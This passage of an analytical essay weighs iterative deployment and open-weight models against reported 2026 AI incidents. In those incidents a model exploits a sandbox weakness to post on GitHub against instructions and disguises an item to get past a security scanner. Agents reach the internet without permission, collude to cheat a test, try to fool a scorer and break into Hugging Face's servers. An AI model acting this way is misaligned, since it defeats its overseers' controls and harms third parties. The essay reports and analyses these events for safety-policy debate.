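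He also thinks the precautions would tend to fail together. Suppose a developer has four safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four will fail one time in 10,000. But a model that can fool the safety tests may well fool the monitoring too, and if one skill defeats all four safeguards, they will all fail closer to one time in ten.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) takes a view much closer to Jeffries's. He thinks progress has been fast but smooth, and expects new advances to bring "ordinary engineering challenges" without completely breaking existing alignment methods. Both men are extrapolating from the same few models. Mowshowitz's view is hard to test because it allows for years of smooth progress followed by one bad jump, but developers can prepare for such a jump by deciding beforehand what would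 make them stop. Mowshowitz thinks releasing models in steps is worthwhile only if developers also use each release to learn when to stop.

Even if progress is smooth, the developer may not have time for enough steps. Suppose it wants to go from trusting an AI with an hour's work to trusting it with a year's, or about 2,000 working hours. Doubling the length each time would take 11 steps. If close competitors leave it time for only four, each step has to increase the length nearly sevenfold. Yudkowsky argues similarly that a careful laboratory gains nothing by going slowly if a careless one builds the dangerous system six months later. People who favour small steps answer that the careful laboratory could use the time, and its safer models, to do alignment research and help governments set up monitoring. That might work, but it depends on politics as well as engineering.

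A small step is also hard to define. One proposal is to limit how far a new model's behaviour may depart from that of a model people already consider safe, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

Here P(a) is the new model's probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the old model's, and the sum runs over all possible actions. If the old model chose equally between two greetings and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. Now suppose the two models differ only in one situation in a million, where the new model always takes a disastrous action that the old one took once in a billion times. Averaged over all situations, the divergence is about 0.00002, a thousand times smaller. The limit would therefore catch random drift but could miss a rare and deliberate change.

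Mowshowitz adds that a release does more than collect information, which Jeffries's argument ignores. ChatGPT's launch set off a rush of interest and spending on language models and brought OpenAI a great deal of money, and he thinks those were its main effects. If a release speeds up competitors, it shortens the time available for fixing what users find. OpenAI itself says in its statement that some future models may be too risky to deploy, and that it would probably learn about those by testing them in secure, controlled settings.

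### Copies that nobody can repair

ChatGPT and GPT-3 both ran on OpenAI's servers, so neither example shows that releasing a model and then repairing it works for the open models Jeffries is defending. In a May 2024 post on X, Jeffries attacked SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. He read it as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, including altered ones, and called this "impossible" for a model that people had distributed widely. A developer who can't shut down those copies also can't force a repair onto them.

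In his June 2024 round-up, Mowshowitz called what Jeffries and the AI researcher Joscha Bach had written about this bill "hyperbolic misinformation". He said he mentioned it only because the investor Paul Graham had reposted it, and he updated his list of people to ignore. He didn't discuss whether AI has to be released to become safe. Elsewhere in the round-up, he argued that critics had misunderstood the shutdown clause and that it did not rule out open models. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

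In an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, the House Science Committee Democrats objected to shutdown powers on commercial grounds, arguing that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could shut down at any time. They also cited federal advice to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them. A government can learn through monitoring that something has gone wrong, but by then the model is on people's computers, though the government could restrict the next one.

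Jeffries argues that openness lets more people find and fix the faults, and that secrecy is a poor defence anyway because thieves can steal a model from behind a company's firewall. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, though fewer people have them. His argument mostly holds for accidental faults in open models, because someone publishes a better version and people who want a reliable model switch to it. But a criminal who likes the old version has no reason to switch. One research team demonstrated a self-spreading program that ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines, so no AI company could monitor it or cut it off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the research in his newsletter.

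Mowshowitz therefore thinks developers can responsibly be much bolder with closed models than with open ones. He draws the same lesson from GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. That fear now looks silly, but he says the point of going in steps was to test it "while still being able to turn the damn thing off".

Scott Alexander takes a more relaxed view in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), although he agrees that nobody can permanently align an open model, since anyone can download and retrain it. He is neutral about banning such models. The best open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years, so if companies learn to align closed models, people would have about six months to prepare for a dangerous open one, with the aligned models' help. This suggests an approach that Jeffries doesn't consider,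 in which the public tries out each new level of ability on closed models first. People would then know what to defend against when open models caught up, even though the closed models' guardrails wouldn't carry over.

Alexander would act before a disaster only if waiting for a smaller one first would be too late. He thinks an AI takeover meets that test, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal hacking meets it, because hackers would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. His reasoning about bioterrorism is similar. Most such attacks have killed nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should provoke a crackdown before a much larger one happens.

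He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. If attempts came once every two years on average and AI went from the lower figure to the higher in a year, the chance of no attempt in that year would be about 60%. Alexander thinks better AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that even if it didn't, hacking alone would alarm governments.

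## What did the failures of 2025 and 2026 show about repair after deployment?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a repair that fits Jeffries's argument well. The model involved could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

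Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one internal test, OpenAI gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its entry on GitHub. When a security scanner blocked it on another task, the model disguised the item that had triggered the scanner and told the user what it was doing.

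OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

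Jeffries has made no known public comment on the 2026 incidents, but this one supports two steps of his published argument. The testers had not imagined these failures, and OpenAI could fix them only after somebody had seen them. Better memory for instructions, an ordinary reliability repair, also kept the model aligned for longer. But the episode can't show that the public finds more faults than a closed team, because the public never had the model. OpenAI limited access, watched the model and could switch it off, but could not take back what it had posted. The company quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. That did no harm in a programming contest, but it would have if the model had posted something dangerous.

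Alignment researchers would put more weight on the scanner case. The model wrote that it was getting round a rule, so it had not forgotten the rule, and they would suspect that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever stood in the way. They would also expect training against known failures to remove mainly those failures, as Wentworth argued. OpenAI has some evidence against this, because models that improved on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in real use, but a few weeks with one model isn't long enough to settle the question.

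Jeffries's cycle worked publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users absurdly. People posted examples, which supplied both proof of the fault and pressure to fix it, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because the measured results looked good.

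### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day after OpenAI published its report on the long-running model, it disclosed a much more serious failure. AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do without them.

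The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of the activity. |
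| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages during a hacking test. They let the test continue. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared server. OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the weaknesses it has found. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Within about a day, agents are back online and exchanging messages again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
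| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that its own models were responsible until nine days after the break-in began and eight weeks after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation.

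The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Both companies could repair most of the damage. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and began monitoring the written reasoning of its stronger models in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run where they use tools. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

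Two outside groups investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart helped one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Many tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort gained them nothing. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards or planned repairs, so their findings can't confirm that the repairs are adequate.

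This failure doesn't fit a policy of releasing and then repairing, because OpenAI had not released the model and the harm fell on another company during testing. Korzekwa had warned of that possibility. The failure also shows how a repair can fall short. In early July OpenAI's staff fixed the server, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, but they did nothing about the agents' readiness to look for another way out. An alignment researcher would say that OpenAI had patched the server when the fault was in the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first message board. The company later found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common over one of the model's training runs, and that the training had rewarded them.

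Jeffries's argument suggests instead that OpenAI failed to use guardrails it already had, and there is good evidence for this. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, its tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Staff had seen parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the people in charge of the July response didn't understand what the messages meant. Better engineering and management might well have prevented the attack.

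But a hundredfold reduction in failures helps less when failures spread. A guardrail that stops 99 agents out of 100 may not be enough if the hundredth can share what it found with the rest. At Hugging Face, one agent found a way to extract data and shared the method, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical, but their refusal didn't stop the others.

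The best evidence for Jeffries's views on openness comes from the clean-up after the attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drawing a conclusion much like Jeffries's, that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". The case for giving defenders open models is strong here, but it doesn't follow that open models are easier to repair. OpenAI was able to shut down the model that caused the breach because it held the weights.

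METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the break-in was not an isolated event. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a hacking test in which agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work by October. OpenAI went through the same cycle of pause and repair, and in both cases the failure occurred in testing, before any public release.

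### Holding models back

After the break-in, developers began to make more repairs before release, and some before training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Altman saying that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new abilities. Fortune (2026) says the wave of incidents prompted an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

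Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident prompted the training delay.

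Jeffries praises guardrails, and misuse filters are one kind. But Anthropic wants better filters in place before the public gets the model, whereas ChatGPT's guardrails were improved after release. Stability AI made a similar choice to Anthropic's when it delayed Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training delay is harder to fit into Jeffries's approach, because nobody can find faults in a model that doesn't exist yet. To alignment researchers, that delay follows directly from the July incident.

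It is hard to know how much Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining changes. Commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company were faking a pause it had announced so publicly.

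Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and thinks developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Although he is one of the sharpest critics of Jeffries's side, he largely agrees with Jeffries about today's systems, granting that safeguards solve most of their problems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects.

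The agreement may not extend to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and nobody has counted how many colleagues share their view, but the July incident makes their account easier to believe. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

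The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Jeffries's case for public testing is an argument against this. Alignment researchers have a different objection, which Anthropic's spokesperson gave to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Hugging Face's experience had already shown this. Internal use worked better with OpenAI's long-running model because the company was watching closely enough to notice the trouble and stop it. Developers can't repair failures they don't notice, and noticing them may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that allow people to oversee frontier models are weakening.
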